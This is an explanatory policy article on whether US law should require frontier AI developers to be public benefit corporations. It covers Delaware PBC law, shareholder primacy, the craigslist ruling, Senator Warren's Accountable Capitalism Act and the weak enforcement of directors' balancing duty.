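# Requiring frontier AI developers to be public benefit corporations

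## What a public benefit corporation is, and which AI developers are one

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects, against shareholders' financial interests. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, created its version of the PBC in 2013. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are PBCs. Their main American rivals are ordinary corporations.

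Some reformers want the law to require every frontier AI developer to be a public benefit corporation, or want it to impose a similar duty toward the public on the developer's directors. The effect would depend partly on what ordinary corporate law now stops directors from doing, which is less than people often suppose.

### Who owns, elects and sues whom

A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the company's largest decisions or delegates them. A shareholder who dislikes the company's direction can vote against the directors, sell their shares or, in some circumstances, go to court.

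Many technology companies issue founders a class of shares with extra votes, so one person can own a modest part of the company and still choose its board. Elon Musk holds about 84% of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its shareholders. A breach usually injures the company itself, but the board decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom vote to sue their own members. A shareholder can therefore bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must normally have owned shares when the wrong took place, and must either first ask the board to act or explain why asking would be pointless. If the harm falls on the shareholder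 directly, as when a board strips one investor of voting power, that investor can sue in its own name.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit. Customers, employees and neighbors of a data center generally have no standing to enforce directors' duties, even when a board's decision harms them badly, though they may have other claims in contract, in negligence or under a statute. Turning the company into a PBC does not by itself give them standing. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only shareholders with a minimum holding may sue over how directors balance competing interests.

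### Shareholder primacy and the craigslist case

Under the traditional American norm of shareholder primacy, directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) write in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that when safety conflicts with profit, this norm dictates that financial returns should prevail, especially in Delaware.

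The usual illustration is a 2010 Delaware ruling about Craigslist, a website that publishes classified advertisements, most of them free. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% of Craigslist in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary of the case by the law firm Potter Anderson. The founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned the rest and controlled the board, and they did not want to make more money from the site. eBay then launched a competing classifieds site in the United States. In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures, and eBay sued.

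One measure was a rights plan, or "poison pill", which let the other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if any outsider acquired 15% of craigslist. This would shrink the outsider's stake, so in practice eBay could no longer sell its whole holding to a single buyer. The two men also had craigslist offer shareholders one new share for every five on which they gave the company first refusal in any sale. They accepted and eBay declined, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9%. They also staggered the board, so that only one of its three seats came up for election each year. Before that, a shareholder with a quarter of the votes could win a seat by casting them all for one candidate, so the change ended eBay's power to choose a director.

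Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs. Chancellor William Chandler canceled it (Delaware Courts, 2010). He wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from eBay.

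The ruling is narrower than its famous sentence may suggest. Chandler found that the two men had adopted the pill to punish eBay, and that the distinctive culture they invoked was a fiction. He thought the pill would have been an unreasonable way to protect that culture even if it had existed. He also observed that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, there would have been nobody to object. The ruling therefore concerns directors who openly disclaimed the aim of maximizing value, used a takeover defense to make that choice outlast them, and did so over a large investor's protest, which few boards will ever do.

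### The business judgment rule

The other two measures show how much the outcome depends on how strictly a court reviews the directors' decisions. Chandler required the directors to justify the pill as reasonable, because boards can use pills to keep themselves in office. He applied a stricter test to the new shares because the two men stood on both sides of the deal. They had to show that it was entirely fair, and he canceled those shares too. He reviewed the staggered board under the ordinary, deferential standard and let it stand, although the same two directors had adopted it on the same day and it did eBay real harm. Delaware law allows companies to stagger their boards and does not guarantee minority shareholders a seat.

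That deferential standard is the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and it leaves their decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder must produce evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, had not informed themselves, or acted in bad faith. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors must prove that what they did was entirely fair. If not, the case is effectively over, and the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

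The business judgment rule considerably weakens shareholder primacy. Chandler accepted in the same opinion that spending on people other than shareholders must eventually produce value for shareholders. But he added that, under the rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will do so.

If the board of an ordinary corporation holds back an AI model for six months of further testing, it can point to the lawsuits, regulation and lost customers that a serious accident would bring. A shareholder who sued because the delay cost too much would have almost no chance of winning. The directors would lose only if they did something extreme, such as announcing that they were not trying to benefit shareholders at all, as craigslist's directors in effect did. Courts would defer equally to a board that released the model after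 a week, as long as it had informed itself and had no conflict of interest.

So the law as stated differs from how courts apply it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the wealth-maximization norm as binding but grant that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. In their view, managers still lean toward profit because other legal and nonlegal norms and practices push them that way. Shareholders elect the directors, much executive pay comes in shares, and a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing has to persuade investors to supply the money. These pressures work without lawsuits, and changing directors' legal duties would leave most of them in place.

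### Where the form came from

The Delaware PBC belongs to a family of state-law forms that lawyers call benefit corporations, which began as a response to shareholder primacy. Kelly (2025) recounts in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* that B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes socially minded business, designed the form, and that in 2010 Maryland became the first state to enact it. Delaware followed in 2013. Kelly, a longtime advocate of such reforms, sees the form as marking the difference between making a profit and maximizing it. But she calls it only a beginning and says it needs support from the company's ownership and from whoever picks its board.

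Being a public benefit corporation would have partly protected craigslist's directors. A charter that named free community advertising as a public benefit would have addressed Chandler's complaint that they had chosen a form unsuited to philanthropic ends, but not his finding that they acted out of resentment toward eBay.

More than forty states and the District of Columbia now offer the form, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University's law school. The number of companies using it is hard to establish. The survey's researchers could confirm close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the 13 jurisdictions with usable public records. Most were in Colorado and New York, and only about a thousand of Colorado's 3,000 or so were in good standing in April 2026. Delaware publishes no comprehensive list, although the researchers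 expect it to be among the states with the most benefit corporations. Companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic are very unusual among benefit corporations.

People often confuse public benefit corporation (PBC) status with B Corp certification. PBC status is a legal form that a company adopts in its charter under state law, and it changes what directors must take into account. B Lab, a private organization, certifies companies as B Corporations if they meet its social and environmental standards. A company of any legal type can apply, and a benefit corporation does not have to. Certification involves an outside check on performance, but PBC status in Delaware does not, so OpenAI's or Anthropic's description of itself as a PBC refers to its charter and does not mean that an outside body has assessed its conduct.

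A PBC has shareholders and may pay them dividends, so it is not a nonprofit either. The two are easy to confuse at OpenAI, where a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a PBC that runs the business.

### The developers' legal forms at the end of 2026

Several leading US developers have changed their legal form, owner or stock-market status since autumn 2025, so older descriptions of them are out of date. The details below were current in early December 2026.

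| Developer | Company at the top | Legal form | Shares listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Delaware PBC | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Yes |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Yes |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Yes |
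| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Ordinary for-profit corporation, Texas | Yes, since June 2026 |

OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the new company and Microsoft 27%, the Grunin Center reports, but the Foundation's special class of shares lets it appoint every director. In June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public offering but had not set a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI had not listed by late November, and Parekh still expected it to do so in 2027.

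Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists the registrant as "Anthropic, PBC", a Delaware corporation. Its founders hold a special share, and a trust also helps choose directors, so neither PBC's board answers to ordinary shareholders alone.

xAI takes the most untangling. It was once a PBC itself, and it merged with SpaceX in early 2026. It took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. The parent is a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on June 12, the date given in Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). SpaceX was in merger talks with Tesla in late November, so this row of the table may soon need changing again.

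Despite these differences, the companies describe their missions in similar terms. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) notes how similar the two are. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh its mission because it is in the charter, whereas Alphabet's managers can rewrite a mission statement whenever they like and its directors have no separate duty to weigh it. Lévesque doubts that this matters much in practice, and argues that all of these companies end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interest.

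A mandate would therefore affect developers unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations, so it would mainly stop them from giving up that status. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX would have to convert, or perhaps convert only the subsidiary that builds the models. In that case, the parent might be the only shareholder able to sue. Directors of these four companies already have wide freedom to put safety ahead of quick profit, but a mandate would oblige them to consider the public's interest in each decision. Would that obligation lead a board to release a model later or pay for more safety work?

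## The proposals to make the form compulsory, and the argument for them

Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, made the plainest demand for a mandate. "Every AI company should be required to become a benefit corporation," he wrote in early 2024 in ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist*, a column for people who invest with social aims. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI the week before, accusing it of abandoning its public mission, and technology leaders had responded with an open letter about building AI for a better future. Kassoy trusted neither side, and he pointed out that the letter committed its signers to nothing. It reminded him of 2019, when the chief executives of the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, announced the end of shareholder primacy and then, after investors criticized them, said they would not do anything differently.

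Kassoy turned to corporate law partly because he thought even a well-run federal government would struggle to write and enforce rules as fast as people develop AI. A duty on directors would at least apply to products that no regulator had foreseen. But he also wanted regulation, and he did not think the form would work alone. He wrote that the legal structure is insufficient if a company has no shareholders willing to hold it to its duty. He suggested adding a purpose trust, which would hold votes in the company and have to cast them in the public interest, much as the clothing company Patagonia had recently arranged. He also wanted independent bodies to write performance standards, and developers to disclose all of their code. Without standards and disclosure, he said, the public would still be relying on the company and its investors.

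The campaign to make the form compulsory was aimed at businesses in general before it reached AI. The "core reform" in B Lab's *Can We Restore Trust in Capitalism with Benefit Governance?* is a mandate for both companies and investors. Kassoy co-wrote a 2020 policy paper that included a draft federal statute, and his co-authors Alexander, Ensign-Barstow and Palladino explain how it would work in *From Shareholder Primacy to Stakeholder Capitalism*. Every business in interstate commerce would have to incorporate under a state law that makes directors account for the company's effects on social, natural and political systems as well as its financial returns. States would still write corporate law, but no sizable company could use a form that lacked this wider duty. In Canada, a senator has introduced a bill that would make a similar duty the default for every federally incorporated business,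 according to B Lab's *Canada's 21st Century Business Act Aims to Supplement Profit*.

### Senator Warren's bill

The closest a member of Congress has come to introducing a mandate is the *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024), U.S. Senate bill S. 5493. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, first introduced a version in August 2018 and another in December 2024. The later version went to the Senate's commerce committee and lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks afterward. The bill is not specific to AI. *Warren Renews Fight for Economic Growth That Benefits Workers* (2024), published by her office, argues that companies that maximize returns to shareholders mostly enrich people who are already rich, because the richest tenth of American households own about 93% of the corporate shares held by Americans.

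The bill would cover any corporation or limited liability company with more than $1 billion in gross receipts in a tax year, counting affiliated companies together. Each would need a charter from a new Office of United States Corporations in the Department of Commerce, on top of its existing state incorporation. Companies already above the threshold would have two years to get one. A company that missed its deadline would not count as a corporation under federal law until it complied. This would be a large change in American practice. *The Federal Option* (Simmons, 2021) notes that the country has debated federal charters for over 200 years without adopting a law to require them.

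OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX all take in far more than $1 billion a year, so all six would need the charter, along with airlines and supermarket chains. But a revenue threshold is a crude way to pick out dangerous AI, because a new laboratory could train a very capable model years before it had a billion dollars in sales. A bill aimed at AI would more likely base its threshold on computing power or on tests of what the models can do.

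The charter would commit the company to a "general public benefit", which the bill defines as a material positive impact on society from the company's business and operations taken as a whole. Directors would have to seek that benefit and balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects. In doing so they would have to consider:

- shareholders
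- the workers of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers
- customers
- community and societal factors
- the local and global environment
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests
- its ability to achieve the general public benefit

They could also consider other things, and would not have to give any of these interests priority over another. Officers would owe a similar duty in matters where they had discretion and that seemed likely to affect the public benefit materially.

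This would require an AI developer's board to consider strangers whom a model might harm before releasing it, though the board could still decide to release it. The phrase "community and societal factors" is broad enough to cover fraud, cyberattacks and much else.

The law firm Davis Polk's note on the earlier version, *Senator Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act Modeled on the Public Benefit Corporation*, traces the wording of the duty to benefit corporation statutes that states had already passed. Warren's other provisions go well beyond those statutes. Employees would elect at least two-fifths of the directors. Directors and officers would have to keep any new shares for at least five years, and could not sell any shares for three years after the company bought back its own stock. Political spending on candidates would need the approval of 75% of shareholders and 75% of directors.

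Employee directors might change an AI developer's decisions more than the balancing duty would. They would vote on those decisions, so their influence wouldn't depend on how a court later judged the board's reasoning, and some would know the models well. But employees of AI developers often own shares, and they might want a quick release as much as any investor.

### How the bill would enforce the duty

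Warren's bill also copied the weak enforcement of benefit corporation law. Directors and officers would not owe a duty to people just because the public benefit is supposed to help them. The company would not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit, and its directors and officers would owe them only if the charter said so. A director who made a business judgment in good faith would automatically satisfy the duty if they had no personal interest in the matter, had gathered as much information as seemed reasonable, and rationally believed that the decision served the company.

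Only the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, could sue. Those shareholders would need to have owned at least 2% of a class of the company's shares, or 5% of its parent, at the time of the decision. They could combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but at the largest developers few investors besides founders and big institutions would reach it alone.

Suppose a developer's safety staff ask for three more months of testing, the board releases the model immediately, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Under the bill, the hospital could not sue. A pension fund with 2% of the shares could, but it would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had not informed themselves or had acted irrationally. The minutes of one careful board meeting might defeat its claim. If the fund won, it would probably get an order about the company's future conduct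 rather than money.

Section 9 of the U.S. Senate bill sets a far harsher penalty, loss of the charter, for different offenses. A state attorney general could petition the Office to revoke the charter of any covered company that is organized or does business in that state. The Office's director would have to consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had addressed the causes, for example by dismissing the executives responsible. The director would need the approval of the Secretary of Commerce, and a court could review the decision. Revocation would take effect a year later.

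Failing to pursue the public benefit is not among those grounds for revoking a charter. A reckless release that broke no law would not count as illegal misconduct, so the Office would have little basis for revoking a charter over it until another statute prohibited the release. The director would only have to consider these factors, however, so an aggressive director might try to go further and see what the courts allowed. The Office could also revoke a charter if a company went 180 days without enough employee directors, or if it knowingly or repeatedly broke the rule on political spending, but no comparable provision enforces the duty to balance.

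Anne Kim of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, liked the aim of the 2018 version but not its compulsion. In *Two Cheers for Sen. Warren's "Accountable Capitalism Act"* (2018), she predicted lawsuits over what the new charter meant and warned that companies would stay below the threshold or leave the country. She argued that a company that embraces responsibility voluntarily is more likely to mean it, and proposed a lower tax rate for benefit corporations that could prove their commitment.

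Her worry about companies staying small hardly applies to frontier developers, which need enormous revenue to pay for computing, and the 2024 text would let the Office write rules against deliberate avoidance. The risk that developers would relocate is a better objection, because the bill covers only companies organized under the law of a US state. Employees and customers can also now infer at least a little about a developer's intentions from its decision to become a PBC, and they would lose that information if every developer had to be one.

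### Proposals aimed at AI

Neither Congress nor any state has enacted a law requiring AI developers to be benefit corporations. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills as of August 3, has a long section on restrictions for developers, but no bill in it would prescribe a corporate form. The list is selective, so it may omit an obscure bill.

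Legislators have preferred to regulate developers' conduct rather than their corporate form. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Illinois, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to the law firm Akerman. These rules apply equally to PBCs and ordinary corporations.

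A proposed California ballot initiative would have the opposite effect to a mandate, because it would create a state commission to regulate only those large AI companies with public benefit or nonprofit status, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). These companies would pay the commission 1% to 2% of their California revenue each year. Fines would start at 5% of annual gross revenue and could reach 100% for uncorrected violations. The companies would also need permission before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities, according to the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026).

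The Attorney General's summary refers to companies incorporated "under California law", which, read literally, would exclude OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, both Delaware corporations. The Legislative Analyst describes the test more loosely as a connection to California. On either reading, Alphabet and Meta would not be covered, and a PBC could avoid the rules by giving up its status. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* proposes a milder rule with a similar flaw, requiring AI companies that are PBCs to publish detailed annual reports and submit to independent audits. Rules like these burden only the developers that volunteered for a public duty.

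Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that the law should encourage or require other important AI startups to adopt structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss sets two conditions: the structure must improve the startup's decisions, and it must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses useful technology. On the first, Weiss finds that PBC status constrains directors very weakly and gives outsiders almost no means of enforcement that an ordinary company could not provide. A startup can already write a veto over risky decisions into its charter or, since a recent change to Delaware law, into a contract with particular shareholders.

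The second condition matters less for a mandate on frontier developers alone. Weiss worries mainly about typical startups, which cannot risk putting investors off, and the half-dozen companies at the frontier are not typical startups. But if Weiss is right that the form rarely changes decisions, its having few drawbacks would be a weak reason to require it.

### Why supporters want compulsion rather than choice

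Any developer can become a PBC today, so supporters of a mandate have to explain why companies should not keep that choice. Their main answer is competition. Alexander and colleagues, who do not doubt executives' good intentions, point out that a company's accounts do not distinguish profit earned by using energy efficiently from profit earned by skimping on pollution controls. A company that refuses the second kind of profit has less money to spend on staff and pays more for capital than rivals that take both. B Lab's *Policy Engagement* likewise argues that voluntary commitments create "an uneven playing field".

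Skimping on safety tests is an AI developer's equivalent of skimping on pollution controls. A developer that spends three extra months looking for dangerous behavior may lose customers to one that does not. Investors can foresee this, and might prefer a company whose directors have no duty that could lead them to delay a release.

The evidence that investors penalize the PBC form itself is thin. Weiss observes that venture capitalists look at dozens of startups for each one they back, so a company with an unusual structure risks losing their attention before it can explain itself. A mandate would remove this disadvantage, because every frontier developer would have the same form. But Weiss also says that investors find PBCs less strange than other unconventional forms, and that they overlook almost any oddity in a company with famous founders. Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to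 twenty times the industry norm. The two leading PBCs have therefore hardly felt the disadvantage that a mandate would remove.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that a voluntary commitment may not last. A PBC's shareholders can drop the status by a simple majority, as the investment firm Variant points out in *AI Governance*. Kassoy's column listed xAI among the AI companies that had already adopted the form, but xAI now belongs to an ordinary Texas corporation. Weiss describes how investors gained bargaining power at OpenAI as its need for capital grew, and reportedly used it to push the company further from its nonprofit origins. So a voluntary commitment is most likely to fail when a developer is spending the most on its models, which is also when the public has the most at stake. Under a mandate, investors who wanted to remove the duty would have to persuade a legislature.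 Under Warren's bill, a company could give up its federal charter only after its receipts fell below the threshold. Making the duty harder to drop is useful, however, only to the extent that the duty itself is effective.

The remaining argument is that directors would gain legal cover. B Lab's *Policy Reform* gives the example of paid parental leave, which shareholders could challenge in court if it might reduce their earnings. Under the business judgment rule, however, they would almost certainly lose. Weiss adds that startup investors can promise in advance not to sue over particular decisions, though Delaware courts enforce only narrow and reasonable promises and will not excuse deliberate disloyalty. Venture capitalists also rarely sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. These last two protections would not help the board of Alphabet or Meta much,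 since a listed company's thousands of shareholders have made no such promises and have no such reputation to protect, but the business judgment rule would still apply.

A mandate would protect directors who want to be candid about their reasons for safety measures. After the craigslist ruling, directors of an ordinary corporation have a reason to present every safety measure as good for business. PBC directors can say that they delayed a model to protect the public and that shareholders will bear some of the cost. This may matter inside the company too, because an engineer who argues for a delay would not have to show that it is profitable.

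The other situation is a sale. When an ordinary Delaware company is about to be sold for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price for shareholders and may not accept a lower one to protect other people's interests. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Do Public Benefit Corporations Live Up to the Hype* (2024) says a PBC's board can, and often must, turn down a higher bid if it believes the buyer will not maintain the public benefit. A developer with a very capable model could well attract a careless buyer, though few boards will face that decision, and none will face it often.

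### Whether an equal duty produces equal restraint

The comparison with pollution has an important flaw. Unlike an emissions limit, a duty to balance interests sets no number that every company must meet, so each board decides for itself how to weigh those interests.

A mandate would put every frontier developer under the same duty, but the company that acted on it most cautiously would still be at a competitive disadvantage. For example, two PBCs might finish similar models in the same week, with much the same test results. One board might hold its model back for six months, while the other might decide that the medical benefits outweigh the risks and release its model at once. Both boards would have been informed, weighed the public's interest and obeyed the law, but the cautious company would lose customers.

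In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and expects PBCs to enjoy the form's good name while they go on favoring shareholders. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that holds shares in Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form protects boards' decisions from scrutiny by letting them invoke several competing aims at once. His view carries some weight because Patagonia is among the best-known successes of the benefit corporation. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School go further, arguing that managers with this much discretion will use it to favor themselves.

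Alexander and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that discretion alone would fail, and say the problem is power rather than purpose. They want large investors such as pension funds to set common limits for all the companies they own. These investors own shares across the whole economy, so they lose when one company profits by damaging the rest. Directors who owed a duty to everyone the company affects would have a legal reason to follow those limits instead of looking for ways around them.

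This is a serious reply, and it fits some of the AI industry. A fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft gains little if one of them beats the others by cutting its tests short. It could lose heavily if that caused an accident that hurt everything else it owned. It might therefore ask all three to meet the same testing standard, and the directors could agree without arguing that the standard would raise their own company's profits. Such an agreement among the developers themselves might violate antitrust law. Another bill on Steptoe's list would exempt companies from that law when they coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models.

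But the reply depends on shareholders having enough votes to insist, and ordinary shareholders do not control the boards of SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic. Pension funds can petition these companies but cannot outvote the people in control. Even where the funds could prevail, the companies would be equally careful because they all had to meet the funds' common testing standard. Kassoy's independent performance standards or a statute that set minimum tests would have the same effect, and a developer could comply with any of them without being a public benefit corporation.

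## What Delaware law requires, and who can enforce it

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of its corporation statute, numbered 361 to 368. Under section 361, ordinary corporate law applies to PBCs except where the other sections change it. A PBC's directors therefore keep the usual powers and protections, and a mandate would add only the rules in the other seven sections.

### The named benefit

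Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, entities, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect may be artistic, economic, educational, medical, scientific or technological, among other things. Almost any lawful business could name one; a company that sells online advertising, for example, could name the customers it brings to small shops.

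In *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, the Delaware lawyers Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) advise companies to choose a purpose narrower than the statute's definition but broad enough that they will rarely need to amend it. They say, for example, that a company that exists to get nutritious meals to schoolchildren should name that goal in its charter and leave out how it currently delivers the meals.

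AI developers have chosen much broader purposes. Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), and later versions reworded this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes the current benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. It is hard to think of a fact that would prove Anthropic had failed at this. For example, a powerful model might help people defend their computers but also help attackers, so either releasing it early or holding it back for a year might be responsible.

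Vague purposes are common among PBCs. Variant cites Veeva, a software company that promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and Vital Farms, an egg producer whose six public benefits include bringing joy to its customers. But a vague purpose does little harm at an egg producer, because food-safety law already sets most of the limits that matter to the public.

### Entering and leaving the form

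Section 363 used to contain the rules for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC. The legislature has repealed nearly all of them, and the section now only restricts mergers with nonprofits.

Delaware's original rules, set by the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* in 2013, let an existing corporation convert to a public benefit corporation only if the holders of 90% of every class of shares approved, including classes that normally had no vote. Shareholders who did not approve had a right of appraisal, which meant the company had to pay them the fair value of their shares in cash, as set by a court. Legislators intended these hurdles to protect people who had invested in a company whose directors worked for shareholders alone, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's briefing *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020). Few private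 companies would risk having to find that much cash.

| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal for those who opposed becoming one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of shares | Two-thirds of each class of shares | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of voting shares | Two-thirds of voting shares | Yes, but generally not in listed companies |
| 2020 | Majority of voting shares | Majority of voting shares | No special right, though some mergers still trigger appraisal |

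Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, credits the lower barriers with making the form more popular. The governor signed the amendments on July 16, 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Their main effect on a mandate is that a Delaware company ordered to convert would need only a majority vote and would not have to buy out every shareholder who objected.

They also made the commitment easier to undo. Until 2020, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of a PBC's voting shares to approve dropping the status or even rewording its public benefit. Now a simple majority can do either, unless the charter requires a larger vote. Variant cites a study by the law professor Jens Dammann, which found that only four of the 19 PBCs listed on US markets required a larger vote to weaken their mission. Such a requirement can also fail if it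 is poorly drafted. In 2024 a Delaware court let the advertising company The Trade Desk move its incorporation to Nevada by a simple majority, because the company's two-thirds rule did not mention such a move.

Shareholders cannot drop PBC status alone, however, because Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment before they vote on it. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. The founders could therefore win a shareholder vote to drop PBC status by themselves, but to hold that vote they would need the support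 of at least one director whom the trust had elected or nominated.

### The duty to balance

Reformers care about the duty in Section 365 to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Section 364 only requires share certificates to state that the company is a PBC.

The statute does not rank or weight these interests. In his 2025 essay *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, David Yosifon, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that directors have to make an ethical judgment about which interests matter most at a given time. He thinks it would be a mistake to read "balance" as an instruction to divide things evenly. The directors of an ordinary corporation choose how to pursue profit, he writes, but a PBC's directors also have wide discretion over what the company is for. Yosifon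 cites the law professor Michael Dorff, who read the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found no meaningful detail about how any board intended to strike the balance.

Directors must consider the people their company affects, but they owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. Under the next part of section 365, the PBC provisions do not create a duty to the affected people themselves, and Warren's bill copied this limit.

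The same subsection gives directors a safe harbor. It treats them as having met their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A decision meets the last condition if one sensible person might have approved it.

This is close to the business judgment rule, but a PBC's directors can justify a decision by the public benefit or the interests of anyone the company affects, as well as by a business purpose. A board that released a model early could say that the model will speed up medical research, that the income will pay for safety work, or that a less careful rival would otherwise set the industry's habits. A sensible person might accept any of these reasons, and a court would not ask whether they were the best.

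It also does not help a plaintiff to show that the directors own shares and so stand to gain from a quick release. Since 2020, section 365 has provided that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. This is sensible for companies that pay their directors in shares, which would otherwise have no disinterested board. But it also means that the most common reason directors have to favor profit generally does not count as a conflict.

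### When directors have to pay

Delaware lets any corporation adopt an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore usually argue that the directors acted in bad faith.

Section 365 makes that argument much harder to use against a PBC's board. If the directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, or for deciding whether the company may reimburse their legal costs. Before 2020, the charter had to grant this protection. Directors now have it by default, though a charter can still remove it and expose them to damages. A mandate could require charters to do so.

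Directors of ordinary corporations have a duty of good faith to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and to respond to those reports. Much serious shareholder litigation now concerns this oversight duty. An AI developer's board would be vulnerable to such a suit if, for example, it had no way of learning that the company had found a dangerous capability in its own tests. Yosifon thinks PBC directors may escape liability even for bad-faith oversight failures, at least where the failure concerns the balancing duty. If so, converting Alphabet into a PBC would remove one of the few legal threats its directors now face over safety.

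Yosifon may be reading the protection too broadly. It covers only a failure to balance, and section 361 leaves the rest of corporate law in place. A shareholder could still argue that the board ignored signs that the company was breaking a safety statute, since directors may not weigh obeying the law against other interests. But if no statute forbids a dangerous release, the complaint looks much more like one about balancing, which the protection covers, and Yosifon's worry is harder to dismiss. Drafters of a mandate could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves the ordinary oversight duty.

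### The statement to shareholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success
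- an assessment of that success

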